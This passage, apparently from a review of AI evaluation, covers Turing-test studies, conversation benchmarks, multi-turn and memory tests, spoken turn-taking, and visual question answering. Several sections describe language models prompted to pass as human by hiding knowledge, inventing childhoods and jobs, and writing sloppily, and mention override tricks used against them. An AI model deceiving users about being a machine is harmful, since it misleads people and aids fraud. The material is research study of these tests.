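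When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited how directly a witness answered or what a witness did not know. One judge said the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass as human, a model that can answer nearly any question has to hide most of what it knows, since hardly any human could answer as much. Turing anticipated this in his sample dialogue, where the answer to an addition problem is wrong.

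Students were better judges than Prolific workers and asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But they were more accurate with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions does not fully explain their advantage. They also shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human more than two-thirds of the time.

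### A stricter test with an older model

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result. All but one of the participants who judged the machine identified it correctly. The study kept closer to Turing's instructions and set no time limit. It also included the original game, in which a man poses as a woman, to compare the machine with a human impostor.

The machine was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, more than a year before GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen note that judges caught older language models more than 90 per cent of the time in earlier three-party tests. The two studies also differed in their prompts and time limits, so comparing them does not show whether the longer games or the weaker model made detection easy. GPT-5's result at fifteen minutes suggests that the model matters a good deal, but nobody has shown that GPT-5 would pass a test with no time limit under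 Temtsin and colleagues' rules.

### The test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a slower version in May 2026 and expected the machine to fail. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which has far less text available for training than English. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs markedly from the formal written language, so a model trained on public documents might sound wrong in casual conversation.

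Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as a judge and as a human witness on the same screen. The judge typed a question, received both answers at once, said which came from the human, and gave a reason. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

Segersven and Henttonen also had ChatGPT write its own instructions for passing as human. They gave it the same description of the experiment that the participants received and added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. This suggests that ChatGPT 5.2 could work out what seeming human requires well enough for this task, although Bergen had doubted that models could.

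In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarised this with an identification ratio, the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. The ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03, where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 means chance. The model passed under Segersven and Henttonen's preregistered rule.

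With 36 judges, however, the true ratio could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which would mean judges were right about 68 per cent of the time. The result rules out the near-perfect detection that Temtsin and colleagues found, but judges may still have a moderate ability to spot the machine.

The judges' reasons may be more informative than the total. Judges based about a third of their round-by-round verdicts on language, most often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and these verdicts were wrong considerably more often than right. One judge explained a choice by citing a missing comma and a casual word form equivalent to "gonna". Judges did better when they probed for known limits of language models or for signs of a personal history. The classification of reasons is a little uncertain, because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39 per cent of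 the rounds.

This fits the San Diego results, where judges also relied on style and the winning persona used slang. Many people still seem to expect AI to write correctly and formally, so a model can seem more human by writing badly.

### Imitation in six tasks

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They compared 636 people with 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then tried to tell the human answers from the AI answers. The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task.

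Most of these tests were much narrower than the imitation game. A judge read one caption or one finished conversation and, without being able to ask questions, decided whether a person or a machine had produced it.

Zhang and colleagues define imitation detectability as the average of two success rates:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

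Judges correctly identified 67 per cent of the human captions and 46 per cent of the machine ones, so detectability, the average of the two rates, was about 0.57. A score of 1 means that judges were always right, and 0.5 means that they did no better than guessing. Because the two rates are averaged, a judge who called every caption human would score only 0.5, despite getting all the human ones right.

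| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture in a sentence | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Name a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | Well above human judges |
| Converse on an everyday topic | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Name the main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Below human judges |
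| List three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Look around a picture (eye movements) | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Human judges performed close to chance on every task. For eye movements, this is weak evidence that the imitation was good, because people are poor judges of gaze. Judges did no better than chance even when the researchers showed real eye movements over the wrong picture. In the other tasks, most of the models were specialised programs or older language models. When Zhang and colleagues gave all six tasks to one general model, GPT-4o, detectability ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, where a value below 0.5 means that judges were wrong more often than right.

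The AI judges were mostly simple classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into two groups. For captions, the classifier had no access to the picture, but it found regularities in the wording that people missed. In conversation, it did better than people even though it judged single sentences and they read whole exchanges. The model that fooled people most often in conversation, Meta's Blenderbot, was the easiest for the classifier to detect.

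Much of this advantage came from practice, since the classifiers had learned from many labelled answers while the human judges started with none. When Zhang and colleagues gave both sides the same small number of labelled examples, people did better on captions, the two were about level on conversation, and the classifier kept its lead on word association, objects and eye movements. Classifiers also did worse on answers from models they had not trained on, so a detector of this kind would need regular retraining as new models came out.

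A model's ability to imitate people had little to do with its ordinary performance scores. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges mistook BLIP's captions for human ones more often. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a half-hidden dog that people mistake for a wolf. A model that also answers "wolf" successfully imitates people but misidentifies the animal. So passing one of these vision tests is not good evidence that a system understands the scene.

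They also built a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and a machine through a phone app. Judges correctly identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. One of several giveaways was that the model refused a sensitive question because it was an AI program. Judges made some mistakes when the researchers used a Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled, but they improved as the conversations went on. Some of what judges detect in a commercial chatbot therefore comes from its developer's safety training and isn't evidence of how well the underlying model can converse.

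### Small talk, gullible judges and rewarded deception

Critics of these results say that judges wasted their few minutes on small talk. Jones and Bergen reply that judges were free to ask anything, and that people may have stopped treating knowledge and reasoning as distinctively human now that computers are good at both. This is a fair account of why judges behaved as they did, but it does not show what a determined examiner would find. In an adversarial Turing test, informed judges try hard to expose the machine, and they could systematically use the odd remarks and override tricks that worked best in San Diego. Jones and Bergen propose tests lasting an hour or more, with experts, practice and rewards for accuracy. A well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor is to be settled by a similar test.

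Another complaint, as old as ELIZA, is that people are gullible. Judges did pick ELIZA over a real person in 23 per cent of games. But Jones and Bergen found from the transcripts that many of them did so because ELIZA seemed rude or sarcastic and they assumed an AI would be more polite, not because they thought it clever. Carelessness alone would also push the win rate towards 50 per cent, so it cannot explain 73 per cent. Judges who favour the witness with the most slang could produce a figure that high. That is a real weakness, but it lies more in their ideas about AI than in their attention.

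The evidence is mixed on whether better-informed judges are more accurate. In San Diego and on Prolific, people who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. The 33 AI experts Zhang and colleagues recruited for their language tasks were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones. Professional knowledge of how such systems fail probably helps judges more than everyday chatbot use does.

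The last objection is that the game rewards lying. The machine has to invent details such as a childhood and a job, while the human witness only has to be honest. Some philosophers conclude that the test is too hard, since an intelligent machine might be a bad liar. Jones and Bergen accept that the game measures how human a machine seems, and they do not offer it as a direct test of intelligence. They think it is still worth running because a model that can pass as human in a short chat could be used for fraud or replace people in jobs that rely on brief conversations.

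Others would prefer a different target. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that calls for rethinking how people evaluate AI, because the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debate about the field. The law is also moving away from imitation. As 张 notes, the European Union's AI Act requires systems to tell people they deal with directly that they are AI, and Tavus has limited Griffin-Lite to a small group of testers because it is so easily mistaken for a person. A model that followed the disclosure rule in the imitation game would lose every round, however well it conversed.

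## Holding a good conversation, as distinct from passing as human

A good conversational partner's replies are relevant to what the other person just said and consistent with each other. Someone who says they love science fiction films should not say a minute later that they dislike films. A good partner also remembers earlier remarks, asks for clarification when a request is unclear, and clears up misunderstandings. In speech, they also time their replies well, for example by recognizing whether the other person has finished a sentence or paused to think.

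A machine can pass as human while conversing badly. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled some judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off answering, which was believable for a teenager but still a poor reply. Conversely, in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4o as the human slightly less often than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can follow a conversation and ELIZA cannot.

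### Scoring replies before 2023

The easiest way to score a chatbot was to compare its replies with ones written by people. BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in a program's output also appear in a human-written reference text. This works tolerably for translation because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but good replies to the same remark can be very different. Suppose someone asks "How was your weekend?" and the reference reply is "Great, we went hiking." The reply "Awful, I had flu" is good but shares no words with the reference, while "Great, we went Tuesday" is nonsense but shares three words out of four. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that found a poor correlation between such scores and human ratings.

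They proposed asking people instead. Their chatbot, Google's Meena, was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on social media conversations. Raters answered up to two questions about each of its replies: does it make sense in context, and if so, is it specific to that context? If someone says "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer passes on both counts. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) combines the two results:

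SSA = ½ × (share of replies that make sense + share of replies that are specific)

To show why sensible replies alone were not enough, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. Its SSA was only 35 per cent, against 51 per cent for DialoGPT, because none of its replies were specific.

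For the main comparison, people held 100 conversations with Meena on any subject, knowing that it was a chatbot. Meena scored 79 per cent, and the best older chatbots scored about 56. Conversations between human volunteers from the company scored 86. The score averages the percentage of remarks that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Since 97 per cent of the human remarks made sense, only about 75 per cent must have been specific, as people also make generic remarks such as "That's nice".

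Meena's seven-point shortfall does not show that it conversed almost as well as a person. Raters scored one reply at a time, in chats of no more than 28 turns. Meena could use at most the last seven turns, but this limit barely affected its score. Raters also disagreed fairly often, especially about what counted as specific.

Amazon's Alexa Prize contest set a target for whole conversations. University teams built chatbots that people could talk to through Alexa devices. The grand prize, a million-dollar research grant, required a bot to keep judges in coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of 4 out of 5. The University of Washington team that won the first contest, in 2017, averaged 3.17 in conversations of about ten minutes. Emory University's Emora came closer on rating in 2020, with 3.81, but its conversations averaged less than eight minutes. No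 team won the grand prize in the five contests held up to 2023.

### How votes become a ranking

Large language models soon far surpassed these chatbots, and the best-known measure of conversation became a vote by users. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of privately run evaluations, describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the more helpful one.

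To turn the votes into a ranking, software gives each model a rating R, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent. The software looks for the ratings that make the votes most probable, so it can rank two models that no visitor has compared directly. But no human competes, so the ratings cannot show whether even the top model converses as well as a person.

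The ranking can also mislead about the models themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a policy that let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. If a company enters ten equally good versions, one will come out ahead by luck, and the company can publish that one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own versions on the real site and again found large gains, even when the models were identical.

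Developers can also tune a model to the kinds of prompts and answers popular on the site, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises. In 2024 the site's operators found that longer and more heavily formatted answers attracted votes, and they added a correction for style. A more basic limitation is that visitors can vote after one exchange, so they may never learn whether the model would have remembered their question ten minutes later.

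### One instruction, given in pieces

The most influential test of longer conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The paper took tasks that models could already do when they received the whole instruction at once, and tested the same models when they received the instruction bit by bit.

One task is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it be until he has 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, his speed, the target of 60 and the melting. Another language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rephrasing it to suit the conversation. The model under test could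 answer, ask a question or wait. The conversation ended when the model gave the right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model often had several chances to answer.

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions covering six tasks: writing Python code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing data tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times per condition on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

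Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, losing an average of 39 per cent of its original score. GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 73 per cent on Python code and from 93 to 46 per cent on database queries. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording was not the main reason for the loss.

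The ten repetitions let Laban and colleagues measure a model's ability separately from its reliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by 16 per cent on average but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often finish the task, but not reliably, with a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

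The transcripts suggest that this happened because models tended to answer too early, filling in missing details with guesses, and then to build on those guesses after the real details arrived. For example, a model that had been given Jay's speed and target, but not yet told about the melting, might answer that he needs three hours, then adjust that answer instead of starting again. Models trained to reason at length did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

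Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when given the full instruction and 59 per cent when given it in pieces. It scored 65 per cent if the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and 77 per cent if the user restated everything once at the end.

### Repeats on the models of 2026

The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page. Several groups have repeated the experiment on newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team found a slightly smaller loss, 33 per cent, for models from GPT-5 onward. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

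Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used the four tasks with right or wrong answers and put the pieces in a more logical order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used all six tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions that each require several pieces of evidence, and let the models use a document search in most of their tests.

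| Model | Tested by | Tasks | Effect of splitting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | Four of the original six | From over 90% to 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Liu and colleagues | Four of the original six | From 94.7% to 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Li and colleagues | Original six | Loss of 14 points |
| Grok 4.5 | Li and colleagues | Original six | Loss of 16 points |
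| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | Original six | Loss of 19 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Handa and Azad | Factual questions with search | Loss of 5.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Handa and Azad | Factual questions with search | Loss of 0.7 points |

The losses are hard to compare between studies. GPT-4o lost 19 points in Li and colleagues' test, but an average of about 28 on the same six tasks in the original test. Models can be compared fairly within Li and colleagues' results, where the two newest lost less than GPT-4o but still a good deal.

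Handa and Azad found that accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 per cent across ten models when the search used the whole conversation. Much of this loss arose before any conversation took place, because rewording a question changed which documents the search found. Gemma lost almost no accuracy on average, so a model can largely avoid the loss, at least on this kind of task. However, Gemma's answers varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

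In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real medical questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 also did worse on later questions, scoring 59 out of 100 compared with 75 on the opening one. Follow-up questions may simply be harder. *TurnWise* (2026) allows for this by comparing models with their own single-turn performance, and still found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns.

Models do benefit from the earlier messages in a conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares answers to a user's last message alone with answers based on the full conversation. The average satisfaction score was 3.31 out of 4 without the earlier messages and 3.80 with them. A model would usually do better still if the user put the whole request in one message.

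### Guessing, asking and correcting

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the simulated user. When the model makes a wrong assumption, this user gives the next piece of information without objecting, and the model may treat that as agreement. A real person would often say "No, that's not what I meant." This is a fair criticism of the test, but Laban expects losses to be larger with real users because they also change their minds.

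Liu and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that bigger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem, since the user has left out information that the model needs. By the last turn, the simulated user has usually supplied every piece, and models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list. In one of their experiments, a second model rewrote the conversation as a single complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6 per cent. A tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 56.5 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for rewriting. Forgetting therefore does not seem to be the main cause.

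Training helps too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught five small open models to wait for the whole request and then answer as they would have if it had arrived in one message. It concludes that the gap is "largely closeable". The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and it is not yet clear how well the method works on the largest models.

Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced all but the model's last reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write that one again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The earlier replies evidently contained useful work as well as mistakes, particularly in coding, where replacing them did more harm than good. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on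 one model, replacing the replies helped more than simply trying again.

A person who received Jay's opening message would probably ask how many snowballs he needed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests whether models ask for missing information, using logic problems that can't be solved without it. Some models stopped asking too soon. When the researchers rejected premature answers, the share of problems on which one Qwen model gathered enough information rose by 26 percentage points. GPT-5 mini showed no significant improvement, so the weakness varies between models.

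*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a correction but leave their answer unchanged. This was most common in coding, where an early assumption can shape the whole program. The gap between acknowledging corrections and revising answers was modest overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its answers slightly more often than it acknowledged corrections.

### Remembering a long conversation

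LoCoMo, a widely used test of conversational memory, contains ten long conversations that average 27 sessions each. *AMA* (2026), which introduces a memory system for language models, uses 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. Some can be answered from one earlier remark, while others require the model to combine several remarks or work out when something happened.

Recall of this kind is no longer much of a challenge. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some models score almost perfectly on LoCoMo. Each LoCoMo conversation is only about 16,600 tokens long, so a current model can take it in all at once. LongMemEval, a harder test, gives the model about 115,000 tokens of chat history for each question.

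Using a memory is harder than reciting it. According to the survey, the same models scored only 40 to 60 per cent on MemoryArena, where a model has to apply what it learned in earlier tasks to later ones, for example when planning around someone's preferences. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) also criticises existing tests for mostly covering facts that somebody stated outright. A good listener also has to drop facts that no longer hold, such as an old address. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which tests for this.

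*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a conversation where a model needs to use an earlier detail without being asked about it. A user complains in passing about cat hair on the couch. After dozens of turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten easy flowers to keep at home, suggesting lilies and roses. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a good answer leaves them out, but a model may still recommend them even if it could correctly answer "Do I have a cat?"

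Their benchmark has 209 tasks in Chinese, with conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Besides half-hidden facts like the cat, it tests whether models track revised prices, work out what "it" refers to, and wait to act until the conditions for an action are met. GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations, but met every requirement in only 41.1 per cent of its responses.

That figure does not mean GPT-5.5 goes wrong in most long chats, because a single task can have as many as 176 requirements and one miss counts as failure. Ye and colleagues also chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for their difficulty. Many people would forget a detail like the cat after forty turns too.

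### Speaking and listening at the same time

Typed conversation avoids the problem of timing, because pressing enter marks the end of a turn. In speech, people pause mid-sentence, interrupt, and murmur "mm-hm" to show they are listening. Engineers call a system full-duplex if it can listen while it speaks, as people do.

Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of such systems, plays them recorded or synthetic speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which presents a method for building a full-duplex system, lists four behaviours that the benchmark measures. The system should stay quiet when the user merely pauses, murmur acknowledgement at suitable moments without taking over the conversation, reply when the user has finished, and respond when the user interrupts. A later version of the benchmark adds overlapping speech, such as a third person talking to the user.

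Results from October 2026 show how uneven the skills are. *D2* (2026) describes a full-duplex version of the speech model Qwen3-Omni. In one configuration it replied every time the user finished, after about half a second, and took its turn after 99.5 per cent of interruptions. But it stayed quiet during only 19 per cent of the synthetic pauses and broke in on the user during the rest. Another system, BayLing-Duplex, stayed quiet during 72 per cent of pauses but took more than five seconds to reply. A system can reply quickly if it treats every silence as the end of a turn, and it can avoid breaking in if it waits a long time. Doing both is harder because it requires some ability to tell whether the speaker has more to say.

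*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues against judging conversational timing by fixed rules about silence and overlap, because talking over someone can be rude or can show eager agreement, depending on what the speaker intends. Its benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 episodes from recorded conversations between two people. It scores a system's timing against the way people time their replies, given the speaker's probable intention. People scored 0.86, and the best of eleven systems scored 0.47. Even that system made almost no use of information about how a particular speaker usually talks.

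TACT's rankings matched human judgements much better than those of the older yes-or-no rules (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.46). Its low scores for machines are therefore more credible than the near-perfect scores for replying and handling interruptions on Full-Duplex-Bench. Still, researchers have not agreed on one way to measure turn-taking. *TurnBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks for each defining interruptions and backchannels (murmurs such as "mm-hm") in their own way. A newer version of Full-Duplex-Bench uses an OpenAI speech model as the examiner, and *Instruct-FD* (2026) points out that this limits the test to what the examiner can do. Recordings of real conversations avoid that limit, and the organisers of a 2026 contest released a set of them, described in *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

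### Which parts have reached human level

In short typed exchanges, the best models very probably reply as relevantly and sensibly as people do. Meena scored within seven points of people in 2020, and today's models are far more capable. Models also recall facts stated in a long chat better than most people could without notes.

Spoken timing is still well below human level, and the evidence for this is unusually direct because TACT gives a score for people.

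Asking questions, correcting and making use of earlier remarks are harder to judge. Models have clear weaknesses in all three, but the main experiments compare a model with itself or with other models. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 14 points lower when a request arrives in pieces than when it arrives all at once, but a person might not have done better, since people also jump to conclusions and forget what they were told earlier. To find out, researchers could give people the same split instructions and score their answers by the same rules.

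## Understanding a scene, as distinct from naming what is in it

A system can score well on vision tests, as on conversation tests, without doing what people assume it does. This is partly because "understanding a scene" covers several abilities. A photograph of a kitchen might show a toddler on tiptoe at the stove, reaching for the handle of a steaming saucepan. In the doorway, a woman has dropped a bag of shopping and has one foot off the floor.

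| Step | What a system might produce | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | "Stove" | The people, and where anything is |
| Detection | Boxes around a child, a woman, a stove, a pan and a bag | Whether the hand is near the handle or only in front of it |
| Captioning | "A child stands at a stove as a woman comes in" | Whatever the caption happens not to mention, such as the steam |
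| Question answering | "Is the pan hot?" "Yes" | Anything nobody asks about, and the reason for the answer |
| Inference | The woman dropped the bag because she saw the child reach, and the pan may tip before she gets there | Certainty, since other explanations could fit the same picture |

Question answering can involve inference, such as working out why a woman dropped a bag. The abilities a question-answering test measures therefore depend on its questions.

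### ImageNet and the claim that machines beat people

Classification came first. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had one official label, and a program could make five guesses, which helped when a picture showed several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records that the winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014.

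Programs were much worse at locating objects than at naming them. In 2014, when programs had to name an object and draw a box around it, the best one failed on 25.3 per cent of pictures. In a harder task, programs had to find every object from 200 categories, and the best scored 43.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reduced the classification error on the ImageNet challenge to 4.94 per cent, below the human error rate of 5.1 per cent. Its paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, called this the first published case of a program surpassing people on the challenge.

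That human figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. With a sample that size, their true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4 to 6.2 per cent, so a lead of 0.16 points meant little. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, got 12 per cent wrong.

The kinds of mistake matter more than the total. Of the first person's errors, 28 (37 per cent) involved telling apart similar categories, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog. In another 18 (24 per cent), the person did not realise that the right label was on the list. Without those 46 mistakes, the human error rate would have been about 2 per cent. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made only seven mistakes over similar categories in the same images, and removing them would have lowered its error rate from 6.8 to 6.3 per cent. The person never missed small or thin objects, such as a quill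 in someone's hand, but these accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors.

The Microsoft team similarly warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Its program recognised a coucal, a bird few people could name, but had a 49 per cent error rate on letter openers.

Later programs clearly beat the 5.1 per cent figure, but some of the remaining differences in score may reveal little about vision. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found pairs of categories where annotators consistently accepted both labels for the same picture. A program can improve its score on those pairs only by learning which label the test counts as correct.

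### Two proposals for a visual Turing test

Some researchers already wanted a broader target than naming the scene and its objects, which *Basic level scene understanding* called "rather superficial". The paper suggested that a judge question a person or a machine about a picture.

Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, proposed a visual Turing test that a computer could mark. They used photographs of rooms and let people ask any question about them. The answers they collected included 803 different nouns, when the best programs for labelling the parts of such photographs could distinguish at most 37 categories. People also disagreed about the answers, since one person might call an object a night stand and another might call it a cabinet. Malinowski and Fritz therefore suggested collecting several human answers to each question and giving more credit to a reply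 that agreed with most of them.

Three months later, Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, argued that the vague replies that made ELIZA convincing would not work on this test. In a chat, a judge can read meaning into a vague reply, but a question about a picture calls for a definite answer. They are right about that, but a program can still cheat on one of their own examples, "Which object on the table is used for cutting?", by answering "knife" without any picture. They regarded this as a useful test of common sense, but it is a poor way to test whether a program can see.

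*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) describes a test designed to prevent such guesses. Software generates yes-or-no questions about a street photograph, and a human operator supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The questions follow a storyline. For example, the software might ask whether there is a person in one part of the picture, then whether there is a second person, and then whether the two are talking (Brown University, 2015).

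The software also chooses questions for which, given the correct answers so far, yes and no are about equally likely, so guessing is right only about half the time. Without this rule, if nine street photographs in ten included a person, a program that always said yes would get "Is there a person?" right 90 per cent of the time. But yes-or-no answers reveal little about why a system classifies two people as talking.

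Others took "Turing test" more literally. In *Are You Talking to a Machine?* (2015), judges saw a picture, a question and an answer, and mistook 64.7 per cent of a program's answers for human ones. Like the vision tasks that Zhang and colleagues used later, this test measures how closely a program resembles people rather than how accurate it is.

### Visual question answering

Visual question answering, or VQA, became the popular format. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) were dissatisfied with captioning because a program could write a reasonable caption from a rough idea of the scene and knowledge of which words tend to go together. For example, "A child stands at a stove" would be an acceptable caption even if the program had not detected the steam.

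"VQA: Visual Question Answering" (2015) introduced a dataset of questions that online workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. To discourage easy questions, the researchers told the workers that a smart robot could already name every object and recognise people's expressions, and asked them to "stump this smart robot". The questions ranged from counting ("How many bikes are there?") to guessing at intentions ("Is this person expecting company?").

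Ten other people answered each question. The scoring rule was:

score = the smaller of 1 and (number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3)

If two of the ten people said "tan" and eight said "white", a program would get two-thirds of a point for "tan" and a full point for "white". This rule made marking easy and allowed for disagreement. It also favoured short answers, and 89 per cent of the answers were a single word. A program could therefore get full marks for answering "yes" to the question about company without showing that it had detected the second wine glass.

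### Answering from the wording alone

A one-word answer is also easy to guess. *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question scored about 71 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and 30 per cent on the whole test.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, explain where such shortcuts came from. The photographs were unbalanced, so "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is". The workers who wrote the questions could also see the pictures, and people rarely ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless there is one. A program could therefore score 87 per cent on questions beginning "Do you see a" by answering "yes" without reading the rest.

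A model can learn these rules without anyone programming them. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" is much easier to learn than what a clock tower looks like.

### The blind baseline and the gain from vision

To find out how much the image adds to a score, testers subtract the blind baseline from it:

gain from vision = score with the image − score without it

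In Goyal and colleagues' tests, the winner of the 2016 VQA contest scored 60.4 per cent on the original questions. A simpler program that received the questions without the images scored 48.2 per cent. Vision therefore added about 12 points, much less than the winner's overall score suggests.

Benchmarks obtain the blind score in several ways. *SAW-Bench* (2026) uses a separate model that accepts only text. *HumanVQA* (2026) usually removes the image from the same model's input, but substitutes a plain grey picture if the model cannot run without one. The models it tested scored 57 to 94 per cent with the images and 49 to 60 per cent without them.

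The gain from adding images can understate how often a model uses them. A model that scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without them gains 20 points, but it may have used the image on far more than 20 per cent of the questions, because it could have found many answers in the picture that it would also have guessed without it. When the blind baseline is high, the test cannot show whether the model found these answers in the picture or guessed them, so a high baseline is not evidence that the model ignored the picture.

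### Paired images

Goyal and colleagues addressed this by pairing each question with two similar pictures that had different answers. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures resembling the original one. The workers chose a picture for which the question still made sense but the answer was different.

Suppose a test has 100 such pairs, making 200 yes-or-no questions. A model that ignores the pictures receives the same input twice for each pair. If it gives the same answer both times, it gets exactly one right, for a total of 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent. But it gets no complete pair right, so its score by pairs is zero. (A model that tossed a coin for every question would complete a quarter of the pairs by luck.)

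Scoring by pairs is also more accurate for a model that sees some things and not others. If, of 100 pairs, it reads both pictures correctly in 60 and says "yes" to everything in the other 40, it answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly, or 80 per cent. Its score by pairs is 60 per cent, which is the share it could see.

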